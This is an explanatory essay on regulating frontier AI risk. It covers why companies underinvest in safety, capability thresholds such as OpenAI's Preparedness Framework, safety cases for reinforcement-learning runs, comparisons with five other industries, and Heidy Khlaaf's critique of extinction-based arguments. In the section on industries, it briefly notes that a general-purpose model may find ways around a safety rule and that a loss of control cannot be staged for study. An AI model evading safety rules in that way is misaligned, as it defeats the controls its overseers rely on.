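The Dutch pay for their own dikes and live behind them. An AI company that delays a model bears the cost of the delay, but nearly all the people it protects are outside the company, so it spends less on safety. The same problem reduces spending by national governments, though less severely. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counted only American deaths would tolerate a risk 24 times higher than one that valued every life equally.

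Competition reduces it further. OpenAI says that pausing training on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were applying comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). AiNews quotes a clause from the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

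Companies could avoid this trap if they all followed the same rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, but left enforcement open. They would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the company's published figures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027 (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

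Aviation, banking and nuclear power also cross borders, and international bodies set safety standards for all three. The free-rider problem is less severe if the risk is high, because a large country could justify a large budget by counting only the benefits to its own citizens.

### From capability thresholds to safety cases

The capability thresholds that most AI companies use avoid many of these problems because they don't require a yearly probability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing group METR, counts twelve policies designed to keep risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently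 minimized" the risks. For Critical capability, the promise also covers development.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and kept much of the work on the model paused until that work could move to more secure systems. A threshold can therefore lead to expensive precautions even if no one estimates the chance of disaster. But without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how much risk remains afterward. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published one.

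OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, a company should also have to document why the run is safe. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument like those FERC requires from dam owners. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

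According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage.

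A safety case is hard to turn into a probability. If it relies on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 would require each claim to be 99.999% likely to be true. A false claim would not necessarily cause a disaster, but the argument would no longer show that the run was safe.

Touzet and colleagues also warn that a team writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to argue that a system is safe, and may never list all the ways the system could fail. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks such teams should try to show that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's dissenting report is a step in that direction, although its author works for OpenAI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment have drifted from established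 methods, which makes them less effective.

### What five other industries do

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all of them combine fixed tests with estimates of probability.

| Industry | Fixed test or requirement | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a pipe break | Yearly chance of core damage |
| Aviation | An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
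| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of known weaknesses | Expected yearly loss in money |
| Finance | Banks must survive a simulated crash or recession | Loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

They want AI regulators to combine the two as well, but they doubt that a fixed list of accidents can work. A general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to list every credible accident. It may also find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

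The claim that the probability of the worst outcomes must be zero goes too far. No standard for dikes, dams or reactors achieves that, and neither does a fixed test, as Fukushima showed. Even a mathematical proof covers only the dangers that people thought to define. A short list of tests could still be useful, as it is for reactors, if developers add to it after each new kind of failure.

### Nuclear-style rules without the extinction claim

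Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, wants strict assurance for AI but rejects the usual reason for it, the risk of human extinction. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) calls that risk "hypothetical and unproven" and sees no scientific basis for predicting how or when human-level AI could emerge. By contrast, scientists could study nuclear catastrophe through known physics even during the Manhattan Project. She argues that companies that compare their products to nuclear weapons should accept nuclear-style regulation of the systems they already sell.

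She argues that small failures can combine into large ones. Nuclear regulators check everything from the fuel to the concrete, although no single part could cause a catastrophe. She also cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which began with a minor software bug. She doubts that companies that can't prevent discrimination or cyberattacks today could control anything more dangerous. But she opposes a special license for advanced AI, which she thinks would leave the technology to a privileged few.

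In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse technologists of deciding for themselves how much AI risk is acceptable and of using claims about an arms race and extinction to discard established safety thresholds. They want the public to decide democratically how much harm to accept.

Khlaaf's approach doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction, so people who disagree about that risk can still support the same rules. Her objection to the extinction estimates is fair, since they depend mostly on judgment. But an unproven risk may still be large, and TEPCO's decision to wait for more study of the tsunami hazard shows the danger of treating an unproven risk as a small one. The incidents of 2026 don't prove that AI could cause extinction, but they are the kind of smaller failure that engineers should take seriously under her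 own principle.
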